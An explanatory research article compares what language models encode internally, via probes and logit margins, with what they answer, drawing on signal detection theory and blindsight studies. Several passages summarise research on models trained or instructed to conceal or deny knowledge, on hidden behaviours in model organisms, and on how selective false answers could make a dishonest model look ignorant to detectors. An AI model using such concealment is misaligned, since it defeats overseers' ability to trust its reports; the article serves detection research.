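# Measuring the Gap Between What Language Models Detect and What They Report

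## What does it mean for a language model to detect something it does not report?

A dissociation is a result in which one measure shows that a system is sensitive to something and another measure does not. Psychologists have long looked for dissociations in people, usually by comparing what a person says with what the person does. Researchers now look for them in large language models, the programs behind chatbots, by comparing a model's answers with the numbers it computes while producing them. A gap between the two is hard to interpret because a model trained to leave information out of its answers may give the same wrong reply as a model whose information never reaches the answer.

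The best-known human case is blindsight. Damage to the primary visual cortex, the main receiving area for signals from the eyes, can leave a person blind in part of the visual field. According to *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*, Pöppel, Held and Frost first showed that such patients could point to lights they denied seeing, and Weiskrantz and colleagues later named the phenomenon. In *Does delay impair localisation in blindsight?*, Carey, Trevethan and colleagues (2012) retested DB, a patient from the 1970s studies who had lost the left half of his visual field after brain surgery. DB fixed his eyes on a cross while a striped patch, no brighter on average than the background, appeared for a tenth of a second at one of four places in his blind field. He then touched the screen where he guessed the patch had been. He reported no experience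 of the targets, yet his touches landed an average of 2.74 degrees of visual angle away from them. Five men of about the same age who could see the targets missed by an average of 2.47 degrees, and the difference was not statistically significant.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports a comparable case in a language model. The researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, 1,200 logic problems. Each problem listed premises and a conclusion, and asked for a one-word answer, YES or NO, on whether the conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid, and the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. The model answered YES every time, so it scored 50%. But a simple classifier that read the model's internal numbers ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 96% of the time.

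### From text to answer

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It generates text by picking a token using those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating the process, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of layers. The network first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer then updates every token's vector, using the vectors of earlier tokens. Researchers call a token's vector at a given layer a hidden state, and the numbers in it activations.

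*Transformers*, a chapter from an earlier draft of the same textbook, describes the final steps. The model multiplies the last token's final hidden state by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The program then either picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

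The quantity of interest for a YES/NO question is the logit margin, which is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. Suppose the YES and NO logits are 7.1 and 4.0 on one question and 5.2 and 4.9 on another, so the margins are 3.1 and 0.3. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so YES is about 22 times as probable as NO on the first question but only 1.35 times as probable on the second. Greedy decoding outputs YES both times, so the output doesn't show this difference.

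Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and the result is called a base model. Developers then post-train it, a process Jurafsky and Martin divide into instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good responses; preference alignment, in which it learns to produce the kinds of responses that people or other models preferred; and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. These stages reward or correct what the model writes. None of them directly grades the hidden states, so post-training could in principle change what a model reports while leaving the underlying information in place. That possibility is one reason to study dissociations in models, but it does not explain every case, since the base version of Qwen3-0.6B leaned heavily towards YES before any post-training.

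The classifier that read the logic model's internal numbers is a probe. A researcher collects hidden states from many inputs, labels each input with the property of interest (valid or invalid, say), and fits a small classifier to predict the label. A linear probe computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where h is the hidden state, W and b are the weights and offset that the researcher fits, and g turns the result into a prediction. The researcher then tests the probe on inputs it has not met. Villuri and colleagues sorted their problems into 30 logical structures, fitted the probe on 29 of them and tested it on the one left out, so that it could not succeed by memorising the form of a particular argument. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

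### Four places to measure

A researcher can look for the same piece of information in four places: a hidden state, using a probe; the logit margin; a forced choice, where the program prints whichever of two permitted answers has the higher logit; and free text, where the model can write anything. Villuri and colleagues measured all four in Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

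| Where | Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Logit margin | AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Forced choice | Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.923 | 0.943 |
| Free text | Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.932 | 0.848 |

When half the items are true, the accuracy of a two-way answer equals its AUC, so the first three rows share a scale.

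Each step can lose information. The margin depends on only one direction of the final hidden state, so information in other directions does not affect it. The forced choice keeps the sign of the margin but discards its size. In the smallest model every margin was positive, so the forced choice was the same for valid and invalid conclusions. In free text, a model may give neither answer. The 8B model left out both YES and NO in 113 of its 1,200 responses, which accounts for most of its drop to 0.848.

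A model can also gain information when it writes out its reasoning, because it keeps computing with each new token. The margin and the forced choice can't add information about the question to what is in the final hidden state, because the margin is a fixed function of that state and the forced choice is a fixed function of the margin. When Villuri and colleagues let the 0.6B model reason for up to 2,048 tokens, its accuracy rose from 50% to 90.2%. A correct answer after long reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the model had the answer before it began to write.

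### Four claims of rising strength

People who say that a model "knows more than it says" may mean any of four things. The weakest is that the information is present in the model's hidden states. A successful probe, by itself, supports only this claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a hidden state can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to find it.

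To support the stronger claim that the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene on its internal states. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer True/False questions deceptively. They split the model's hidden states into thousands of features and ranked the features in two ways, by how strongly the probe read them and by how strongly they moved the model's True/False margin. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common. Removing shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When the researchers repeated the test over five samples of the data, removing shared features still flipped more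 answers than removing probe-only features, but the gap was smaller (10.5% against 5.9%). Much of what this probe read therefore had little effect on the model's answers.

Internal states can also affect a model's output when probes recover little from them. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that swapping middle-layer states between images changed the model's count, although probes could recover little about the count from those states. *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats behavioural sensitivity, readability by a probe and causal control as three separate standards of evidence. A claim that a system uses information should also specify which output the information affects. DB's brain used the target's position to guide his hand but not his spoken report.

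A still stronger claim is that the model could report the information. Researchers test this by changing how they ask, without supplying any part of the answer. With four worked examples of other problems in the prompt, the 0.6B model that had answered YES to everything reached 81.4%. No one has found a comparable way to get DB to report the information. The standard is higher when the model is reporting its own internal state rather than a fact about the world. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), following a definition by Lindsey, sets four conditions for such a report. It must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, that influence must run inside the model rather than through text the model has already written, and the report must draw on some representation of the state as a state.

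The strongest claim is that the model withholds the information. Withholding means not reporting something one knows and could report, because of an instruction, an incentive or a trained policy. It does not require a wish to deceive. A model knows something only if it can use the information, which a probe's success does not establish. The requirement that the model could report the information excludes cases like DB's. The requirement about the cause excludes habits unrelated to the information, so a trained policy counts only if training directed it at the information itself. The logic model's YES came from training in the loose sense that everything a model does comes from training, but the model answered YES to valid and invalid conclusions alike, and there is no sign that any training taught it to hold back its verdicts.

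Researchers can create clear cases by training a model organism, which is a model they give a known hidden behaviour or secret so that they can check detection methods against the truth. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one to answer every question as if the user were of a particular gender, and to deny knowing the user's gender when asked. It scored far above the untrained model on questions whose right answer depended on gender, so it was using the secret. It could also disclose the secret, since the most effective way to extract secrets from their models was to write the first few words of the reply and let the model continue. The researchers knew that denial was the model's policy because they had trained it in.

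Model organisms do not always behave as their makers describe. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 from a collection called AuditBench. A model passed if it showed its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Seven passed, so a detector that finds nothing in one of the other six may be right.

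### The designs psychologists built

Several experimental designs from psychology bear on these claims, and each began with a particular doubt about human reports.

- Signal detection analysis asks whether a person who says "no" lacks the evidence or merely demands a lot of it; *What Do Models of Visual Perception Tell Us about Visual Phenomenology?* (2022) illustrates how it separates sensitivity (d′), the distance between the internal responses to presence and absence, from the criterion, the response a person needs before saying yes.
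- Confidence analysis asks whether people who say they are guessing are nonetheless surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones.
- Indirect tests ask whether something a person does not report still alters another response, such as the size of the pupil or the speed of reaction to a visible light.
- Exclusion tasks tell people to give any answer except the one they saw or learned, and process dissociation compares the result with a condition that allows that answer, to find out how much of the influence of a memory is under the person's control.
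- Below-chance scoring asks whether someone who claims not to know is avoiding the right answer, since honest guessing on two-way questions should come out near half.
- Recognition tests place the true detail among plausible alternatives and ask whether a person who denies knowing it responds to it differently.

### How far the comparison with people holds

In some respects models suit these designs better than people do. The experimenter knows exactly what the model received and can run thousands of trials. Research on blindsight has relied on a few patients, partly because long sessions of guessing about things one cannot see are tiring (Weiskrantz, 1996, *Blindsight revisited*). Metal clips from the patient DB's operation ruled out the MRI scan that would have shown the extent of his injury, whereas anyone with a model's weights can read every hidden state. Experimenters can also cause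 the internal event themselves. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) added vectors standing for pain, sadness or fear to a model's hidden states, at four strengths, and compared the model's reports with those from sham trials.

Access to a model's internals can help considerably when its output reveals little. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a model instructed to conceal answers it knew. As its false answers grew more confident, the AUC of a detector that used only the output probabilities fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the AUC of a detector that read the hidden states stayed near 0.95. This result comes from one model in one set-up. The need for open weights also limits much of this research to small models; Villuri and colleagues tested models only up to 8 billion parameters.

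The comparison with blindsight is weaker for reports than for detection. Weiskrantz describes a patient, GY, who had two keys for saying which way a spot had moved and two more for saying whether he had any experience of it at all. His answers on the second pair are informative because he and the experimenter share an everyday understanding of "experience". No one has settled what would correspond to awareness in a language model, and a model's "no" may not answer the question in the way GY's did. On essentially every trial in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), one model denied that its computation had changed, whether or not the experimenters had changed it, so its denials carried no information about its state.

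Even in people, researchers dispute what it means when someone with blindsight denies seeing. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, asked whether blindsight is conscious vision in a severely degraded form, and others have suspected that patients are just unusually reluctant to say "I see it". The measurements discussed below concern which information reaches which output, and their results would be the same whether or not the system has felt experience.

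A further weakness is that rewording a model's prompt changes its internal state as well as its answer. DB's injury stayed the same whether the experimenter asked him to point or to speak, but a model computes its hidden states from its whole input, including the question. When Villuri and colleagues negated their question, the model that had scored exactly 50% fell to 38%. To show a gap between what a model detects and what it reports, researchers therefore have to take the probe result and the answer from the same prompt.

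## Does the model lack the information, or only the readiness to say yes?

A model that answers YES to everything may still be able to tell one case from another, but its answers don show whether it can. Signal detection theory treats an answer as depending on both the evidence and a criterion for saying yes. Psychologists use it to measure the two separately in people, and the basic analysis requires only a record of which trials contained a signal and which answers were yes.

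### Evidence and criterion

Suppose a person watches a screen and says after each trial whether a faint light appeared. The theory assumes that each trial produces an internal response of strength x. The nervous system is noisy, so x varies even when nothing appears. In the simplest version, x is normally distributed, with the same spread whether or not a light appears but a higher mean when one does. The person says yes whenever x exceeds the criterion. A yes is a hit if a light appeared and a false alarm if not.

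Measure x in units of the shared standard deviation, and put zero halfway between the two means. The means then lie at −d′/2 and +d′/2, where d′, the distance between them, is the person's sensitivity. With the criterion at c, the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F are

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c),

where Φ(v) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below v. Let z be the inverse of Φ, so that z turns a proportion back into a distance. Then z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the sensitivity, and adding them gives the criterion:

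d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A positive c means that the person leans towards no, which psychologists call a conservative criterion. A negative c, or liberal criterion, means a lean towards yes. Here are two observers, each with as many trials with a light as without:

| | Hits | False alarms | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious observer | 31% | 2.3% | −0.50 | −2.00 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 64% |
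| Neutral observer | 77% | 23% | 0.74 | −0.74 | 1.5 | 0 | 77% |

The cautious observer misses more than two-thirds of the lights and is less accurate, but both observers receive equally good evidence. If the cautious observer became more willing to say yes, the two rows would be the same.

Plotting H against F for every possible criterion, with d′ held constant, produces the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve:

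H = Φ[d′ + z(F)].

Both observers lie on the same curve. The area under it is the AUC, which for two normal distributions of equal spread is Φ(d′/√2), or about 0.86 when d′ is 1.5. Calculating an AUC directly from graded scores, like those of the probes, doesn't require a criterion or an assumption that the distributions are normal.

The formulas for d′ and c cannot be computed when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy, which *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies to models' refusals, is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each response count and 1 to each number of trials. For the small logic model that said YES to 600 valid and 600 invalid conclusions, the correction gives a d′ of 0 and a c of about −3.1. Neither value is very informative, because the same model would get a c of −3.8 if it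 said YES on ten times as many trials, and any model that always gave the same answer would get a d′ of 0. To find out what such a model can distinguish, a researcher needs a graded measure of its evidence or a task that changes the criterion.

### The criterion problem and blindsight

From the 1890s, psychologists showed people things so dim or far away that they said they saw nothing, then asked them to guess what was there. They guessed well above chance. Sidis concluded in 1898 that each person has a second self that perceives what the waking self cannot. Phillips recounts in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that detection theorists such as Eriksen later offered a simpler explanation. They argued that people saw the stimulus consciously but faintly, which helped them guess but wasn't enough for them to claim they had seen anything. Phillips and Block call this the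 problem of the criterion: when people don't report a stimulus, it is always possible that they perceived it consciously but applied a conservative criterion for reporting it. Denials alone therefore don't prove unconscious perception, whether they come from people or from a model that denies on every trial that researchers have injected a concept into its hidden states.

In 1983 Campion, Latto and Smith applied the argument to blindsight. Doctors map a blind field by asking patients whether they see a light, which is a yes/no task. Researchers often demonstrate the remaining vision with forced choice, for example by showing a target in one of two time intervals and asking which one contained it. The patient can pick the interval with the stronger internal response, so the criterion hardly matters. With a d′ of 1.5 and a criterion of 2, a person would report only 11% of targets but choose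 the correct interval 86% of the time.

The theory also predicts how sensitivity in the two tasks compares. In forced choice, the person compares two independent responses. Their difference averages +d′ when the target comes first and −d′ when it comes second, with a standard deviation of √2, so the two cases lie 2d′/√2, or √2 × d′, standard deviations apart. If blindsight is only a matter of criterion, sensitivity in forced choice should be √2 times sensitivity in yes/no, and dividing it by √2 should make the two equal.

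*Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?* (Azzopardi and Cowey, 1997) compared yes/no and forced-choice detection of the same stimulus in a patient with one-sided blindness. His sensitivity was significantly higher in forced choice, unlike that of people with normal sight, so the criterion account seemed to fail. Azzopardi and Cowey then tested moving as well as static targets in *Blindsight and visual awareness*. The patient's criterion differed between the tasks (it was about 2 in yes/no and about 0 in forced choice, by Phillips's account), enough to produce what looked like blindsight when performance was measured as the percentage of correct answers. For moving targets his sensitivity was the same in both tasks, so the difference in criterion could explain everything, but for static targets a gap in sensitivity remained.

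Monkeys show a similar gap. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, trained two macaques to earn juice with eye movements and then removed the left primary visual cortex of each. When a target always appeared in one of two places in the affected half of the visual field, the monkeys looked at the correct place on 94% and 92% of trials. In a yes/no task, where they had to look at a target if there was one and otherwise keep still, they found 51% and 58% of the targets. The researchers varied how often a target appeared to shift the monkeys' criterion and plot an ROC curve, and sensitivity was still lower in the yes/no task than in the two-place task. For faint targets in the healthy half of the visual field, sensitivity was similar in both tasks. Caution cannot explain the missed targets, because both monkeys tended to report a target in the affected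 half, although this bias was not statistically significant for one of them.

A criterion that varies from trial to trial can still lower measured sensitivity, because random shifts in the criterion have the same effect as adding noise to x. If the criterion varies with a standard deviation of 1, a true d′ of 1.5 is measured as 1.5/√2, or 1.06, in a yes/no task, while forced choice is unaffected. Azzopardi and Cowey themselves later suggested this explanation, and Phillips uses it to argue that GY, the patient in these experiments, had one faint conscious signal behind both kinds of answer. He adds that the √2 rule often fails in people with normal sight. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply that the rule held for GY's healthy field and for moving targets in his blind field, so anyone who blames an unstable criterion has to explain why it was unstable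 only for static targets.

The disagreement is about what a criterion is. Phillips treats it as a rule for responding. Michel and Lau argue that the brain may also have a perceptual criterion, a level of activity below which a person experiences nothing, and that both kinds would produce the same hits and false alarms. As evidence, they cite an experiment that made GY equally accurate in both visual fields by showing weaker stimuli in his good field. He still reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good field and 3% in the blind field.

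### A threshold in the wrong place

In Qwen3-0.6B, the model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic problems, the logit margin serves as x, and researchers can read it on every trial. This removes an ambiguity that arises in studies of people, where a criterion calculated from someone's answers is a position relative to the two distributions. *What Do Models of Visual Perception Tell Us about Visual Phenomenology?* points out that this criterion can change because the boundary moved or because the distributions did. In the model's forced choice, the boundary is always a margin of zero, so a bias has to come from where the margins lie.

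The small model's margins averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, but they still tended to be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUC 0.887). Villuri and colleagues measured a d′ of 1.72 along the direction in the hidden state that produces the margin, and 2.28 along the probe's direction.

To test whether the threshold was the problem, they replaced zero with a single fitted value and, as with the probe, tested it on logical structures left out of the fitting. The fitted threshold was 2.93, so an answer counted as a yes only if YES was about 19 times as probable as NO. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. Signal detection theory predicts almost the same accuracy, since an observer with a d′ of 1.72 and a neutral criterion is right Φ(0.86), or 80.5%, of the time.

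The repair worked without labelled answers. Placing the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions were valid, also gave 81.0%. The right threshold depended on the prompt. A threshold fitted to one wording of the question gave 77% to 83% on wordings with a similar offset, but 63% to 75% where the offset differed by two standard deviations. An established method that estimates a model's bias from placeholder text reached only 55.9%.

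Few-shot prompting, which adds worked examples to the prompt, had much the same effect. Adding four examples to the same problems lowered the mean margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and the share of positive margins from 100% to 52%. The AUC of the margin hardly changed (0.880 to 0.893) and the order of the problems stayed similar (rank correlation 0.79), so the examples moved the distributions to the boundary without making them much easier to separate.

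The researchers then varied the prompt across five models from three families, using three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, such as YES and NO, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (a rank correlation of −0.93). Accuracy was at chance beyond an offset of about two standard deviations, however well the margin ranked the conclusions. In the 4B model, correcting the offset cut the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts from 0.107 to 0.022. Much of these models' apparent sensitivity to wording is therefore movement of the criterion.

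With the original prompt, the larger models needed little correction. The 4B model's margins were positive on 46.5% of trials, and fitting a threshold left its accuracy at about 93%. For the 8B model, Villuri and colleagues report an improvement from 84.8% to 94.2%. This gain came from reading the margin instead of free text, since a forced choice with the ordinary threshold of zero already gave 94.3%.

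### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers carry no information, comparing the margin with a probe separates three situations, which Villuri and colleagues define as follows.

| Situation | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Moving the threshold, or changing the prompt |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the hidden states |
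| Absent | Low | About as low | Nothing that reads the existing states |

"Concealed" here means only that a probe can find information that the direction producing the margin misses. It doesn't imply a policy of hiding anything. "Absent" means only that a linear probe found nothing more.

The 0.6B model's gap comes mainly from miscalibration, and a smaller part comes from information that its probe recovers but its margin does not. The probe beat the margin by 0.076 in AUC. At 4B and 8B, the advantage shrank to 0.010 and 0.008, though it was still distinguishable from zero. The remaining advantage has some practical value, since a probe trained on other logical structures gave the right verdict on 63% of the 82 problems that the 4B model got wrong.

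A second task checked that the comparison would not find hidden knowledge everywhere. The prompt described an ant's moves on a grid and proposed a final position, and the model had to say whether the position was right. Each wrong position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone did not reveal the answer, and a probe that saw only the position scored exactly 0.500. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, its margin reached an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost nothing to find. On paths of two or three moves, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704, so the margin captured less than half of the probe's gain over chance. The short paths are therefore a clearer example of concealment than the logic problems, although the signal was weak throughout.

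One result fits none of the three descriptions. When the prompt asked for "B" if the conclusion was supported and "A" if it was not, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options, meaning that it ranked nearly every invalid conclusion above nearly every valid one. The model evidently distinguished valid from invalid conclusions but matched them to the wrong letters. Moving the threshold left accuracy at about 50% because it does not reverse the ranking.

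*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) makes this a general objection to explaining such gaps by a threshold. Laubrock asked six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and they often ranked human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. A bias towards answering "human" shifts every text by the same amount, so it cannot reverse their order. The fault had to be in how the models turned what they represented into an answer. The threshold account holds for the small logic model, where measuring the margin showed that its order was intact, but it would be a mistake to assume it in other cases.

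The logic result also has weaknesses. Some invalid conclusions sound odd, and a model could notice that without following the argument. When the researchers removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still reached 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises in place. The drop was much larger, from 0.915 to 0.592, for conclusions made by swapping two roles in a sentence, which kept the words the same. This is better evidence that the model compares conclusions with premises, but much of the overall signal comes from plausibility. Both tasks are artificial and in English, and the models are small. On factual questions, Gekhman and colleagues had found a larger gap between hidden states and output probabilities, 40% in relative terms.

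Villuri and colleagues also examined the more common experiment in which a model writes its answer freely and a probe predicts whether the answer is right. They calculated ten features of the visible text, including its length, its format and whether it looked complete. When two other language models strictly judged the 4B model's answers, these features predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the hidden-state probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or incomplete conclusions, which a reader could see were wrong. Keyword matching also produced misleading labels. It counted 15.7% of the answers as correct, while the judges accepted only 5.5%, and with the keyword labels probes appeared to succeed, even on new problems. Hidden states may still contain information about correctness when a model writes freely, but a probe's success is weak evidence of this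 until the researcher has compared it with how well the visible text predicts correctness.

### Unequal spreads and the effect of temperature

All the formulas above assume that evidence varies equally with and without a signal. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 8,000 trivia and search questions at each of seven temperature settings, for a total of 168,000 answers. He counted correct answers as signal and wrong ones as noise, and used the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens of its own answer as the evidence. This measures whether a model's confidence tracks its correctness. Psychologists also have a measure designed for this, meta-d′.

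When z(H) is plotted against z(F), the line has a slope of 1 if the two distributions are equally wide and a slope below 1 if the signal distribution is wider. Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. At the standard temperature of 1, the slopes ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, compared with about 0.8 in typical studies of human recognition memory. The models' confidence varied more across correct answers, where it ranged from low to very high, than across wrong ones.

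When the two spreads are unequal, the simple d′ changes with the criterion, although it is supposed to be independent of it. Suppose an observer's plot of z(H) against z(F) is a line with a slope of 0.6 that passes through z(H) = 1 at z(F) = 0. With a liberal criterion, the observer might have 84% hits and 50% false alarms, for a d′ of 1.0. A stricter criterion would give 42% hits and 2.3% false alarms, for a d′ of 1.8. A researcher who compared the two conditions would report a change in sensitivity when only the criterion had changed. Researchers can avoid this error by collecting several points on the ROC curve and using the AUC or d<sub>a</sub>, which divides the distance between the means by an average of the two spreads. Yoshida and Isa did this with their monkeys.

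Cacioli's main question was whether temperature acts as a criterion. The program divides all the logits by the temperature before the softmax, so higher values make improbable tokens more likely. Psychologists can shift a person's criterion without changing sensitivity by adjusting the rewards for hits and the penalties for false alarms, and Cacioli preregistered the prediction that temperature would have the same effect. But raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the AUC, a measure of sensitivity, by between 0.071 and 0.146, far more than the 0.016 he had allowed as equivalent to no change. The criterion also moved, becoming less liberal as the temperature rose, although his analogy had likened high temperatures to liberal responding.

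The rise in AUC does not mean that the models knew more. The base model's accuracy on trivia fell from 59% to 34% over the same temperature range. A higher temperature changes both the model's confidence and the answer that the confidence refers to. In a detection experiment with people, by contrast, changing the rewards does not change the light that the person is trying to detect.

Even with only two possible answers, changing the temperature is a poor substitute for moving the criterion. The probability of YES is then 1/(1 + e^(−m/T)), where m is the margin and T is the temperature. Raising T pulls this probability towards one half for every question, but YES and NO are still equally likely at a margin of zero. Temperature has no effect under greedy decoding, because dividing the margin by a positive number does not change its sign. Moving the criterion requires adding a constant to the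 margin or subtracting one from it, as the fitted threshold did for the logic model.

The study's exact values are uncertain for two reasons. The automatic scoring marked about 30% of correct answers as wrong, and fluency also raises an answer's score on the evidence measure. When Cacioli compared correct answers from the answer key with the models' own mistakes, the models generally gave the mistakes at least as much probability. They did give the correct answers clearly more probability than random wrong answers.

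### What sets the criterion

The simplest explanation for a model's leaning towards one answer is that it prefers a particular word. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 44 open models whether it was wise to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. Most leaned towards No. For 16 of the models, the researchers also reversed the question, for instance by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that No now favoured action. A model that is reluctant to act should stay reluctant under both wordings, while one that merely prefers the word No should lean towards action under the reversed wording. In four of the 16 models, a preference for No accounted for nearly all the apparent caution. The other twelve were still reluctant to act after the researchers had adjusted for that preference.

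Training can change a model's criterion separately from its sensitivity. Dong and colleagues first shifted the criterion by adding a vector to the models' activations. In one Mistral model, this raised the rate of tool calls from 37% to 55% and lowered the criterion, c, from 0.39 to −0.13. They then trained four models to imitate copies of themselves with the vector added. The trained models kept the shift without the vector, and their sensitivity did not change significantly. A developer could therefore make a model reluctant to say yes without removing its ability to tell when yes is right.

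It is less clear that ordinary post-training works this way. Cacioli found that the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B differed by 0.48 in criterion but only about 0.06 in sensitivity on trivia. In Laubrock's authorship task, by contrast, post-training lowered the sensitivity (d′) of the answers by 0.34 on average. Villuri and colleagues found a YES bias of 2.6 standard deviations in the base version of their smallest model, but almost none in the 4B base model. They could not say whether post-training had increased the bias, because the base and post-trained versions used different prompt formats.

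Instructions can also shift a model's criterion, though they sometimes change its sensitivity instead. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* counts an unsafe request as a signal and a refusal as a yes. It reports that system prompts, the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation, mostly changed how readily models refused. But when Cacioli told his models to be cautious, some refused to answer about a tenth of the questions, and their sensitivity fell while their criterion barely moved. Telling a model how common the signal is can also affect its answers. An ideal observer who learns that AI texts have become more common should shift its log-odds by exactly the change in the prior log-odds. Laubrock's base models shifted by less than that, and most of the post-trained ones shifted by more.

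The value of c does not show which of these causes is responsible. A model instructed to answer YES to every question could have the same offset and margin AUC as Qwen3-0.6B, which had no such instruction, but only the instructed model would be following a policy. Distinguishing the causes requires changing the instruction, the incentive or the training, then measuring again.

The estimate of d′ also assumes that the model uses the same rule to turn evidence into an answer on every trial, which a dishonest model could break. A policy of denial applied to every question doesn't change how the questions rank by strength of evidence, and it appears as a shift in c. But if a model gives false answers only where its evidence is strong, its hits and false alarms change by different amounts, and the d′ calculated from its answers falls, as it would if the model lacked the information.

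## When a probe beats the model's answers, is the knowledge hidden?

A probe and a model's answers are two tests of the same system, and the probe can do better for reasons unrelated to hidden knowledge. It may be an easier test, or the researcher may have prepared or scored it more generously. Psychologists faced the same problem when they compared what people could report with subtler signs that they had registered something, and their rules for handling it apply to probes with little change.

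### Rules for comparing two tests

In a direct test, people report on the thing of interest, such as whether a briefly shown number was larger than 5. An indirect test measures its influence on some other response. The classic argument for unconscious perception relies on performance at chance on a direct test and above chance on an indirect test. The argument works only if the direct test is exhaustive, meaning it picks up everything the person is conscious of. Otherwise the indirect effect may come from conscious information that the direct test missed. Ideally the direct test is also exclusive, meaning unconscious information doesn't help people guess right.

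Exhaustiveness is very hard to demonstrate. In *Using direct and indirect measures to study perception without awareness*, Reingold and Merikle (1988) proposed avoiding this problem by making the two tests identical except for the instructions and looking for cases where the indirect test is more sensitive. People who are trying to report a stimulus have every reason to use what they consciously know about it, so conscious knowledge should not help them more on a test that doesn't ask for a report.

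Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, applied similar reasoning to claims that people learn rules without awareness, and set two criteria. The information criterion requires the awareness test to measure the same knowledge that improved performance. The sensitivity criterion requires the awareness test to be able to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least as much of it as the performance test does.

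They illustrated both with an experiment by Lewicki and colleagues. People pressed a button to show which quadrant of a screen contained a target. The trials came in groups of seven, and the target's position on the first, third, fourth and sixth trials determined its position on the seventh. Over 4,608 groups, people became faster on the seventh trial and slowed down when the rule changed, yet none could state any part of the rule. Shanks and St. John pointed out that the sixth trial alone helped predict the seventh. After a target in quadrant A, for instance, the next one was twice as likely to be in A or D as in B or C. Someone who had noticed only this would speed up, but the experimenters would have counted them as unaware because they could not give a full sequence. The speed test also provided reminders that the request for a verbal report lacked, namely the screen, the keys and the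 rhythm of the task.

Even well-matched tests can produce a false difference if researchers analyse them differently. *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* (Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues, 2020) examines experiments in which a barely visible stimulus affects the response to the next one. Researchers usually score the direct test by how often people classify single stimuli correctly, and the indirect test by whether average reaction times differ. Reaction times averaged over thousands of trials can differ reliably even when each trial carries almost no information.

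Their example is the weight of newborn babies. Boys are slightly heavier than girls, with a d′ of about 0.25, so a person who guessed a baby's sex from its weight would be right about 55% of the time. But the average weights of 3,000 boys and 3,000 girls would differ by nearly ten standard errors (0.25 × √(3,000/2)). A researcher who called the guesses poor and the difference in averages clear might conclude that the comparison of averages drew on better information, even though both used the same weights.

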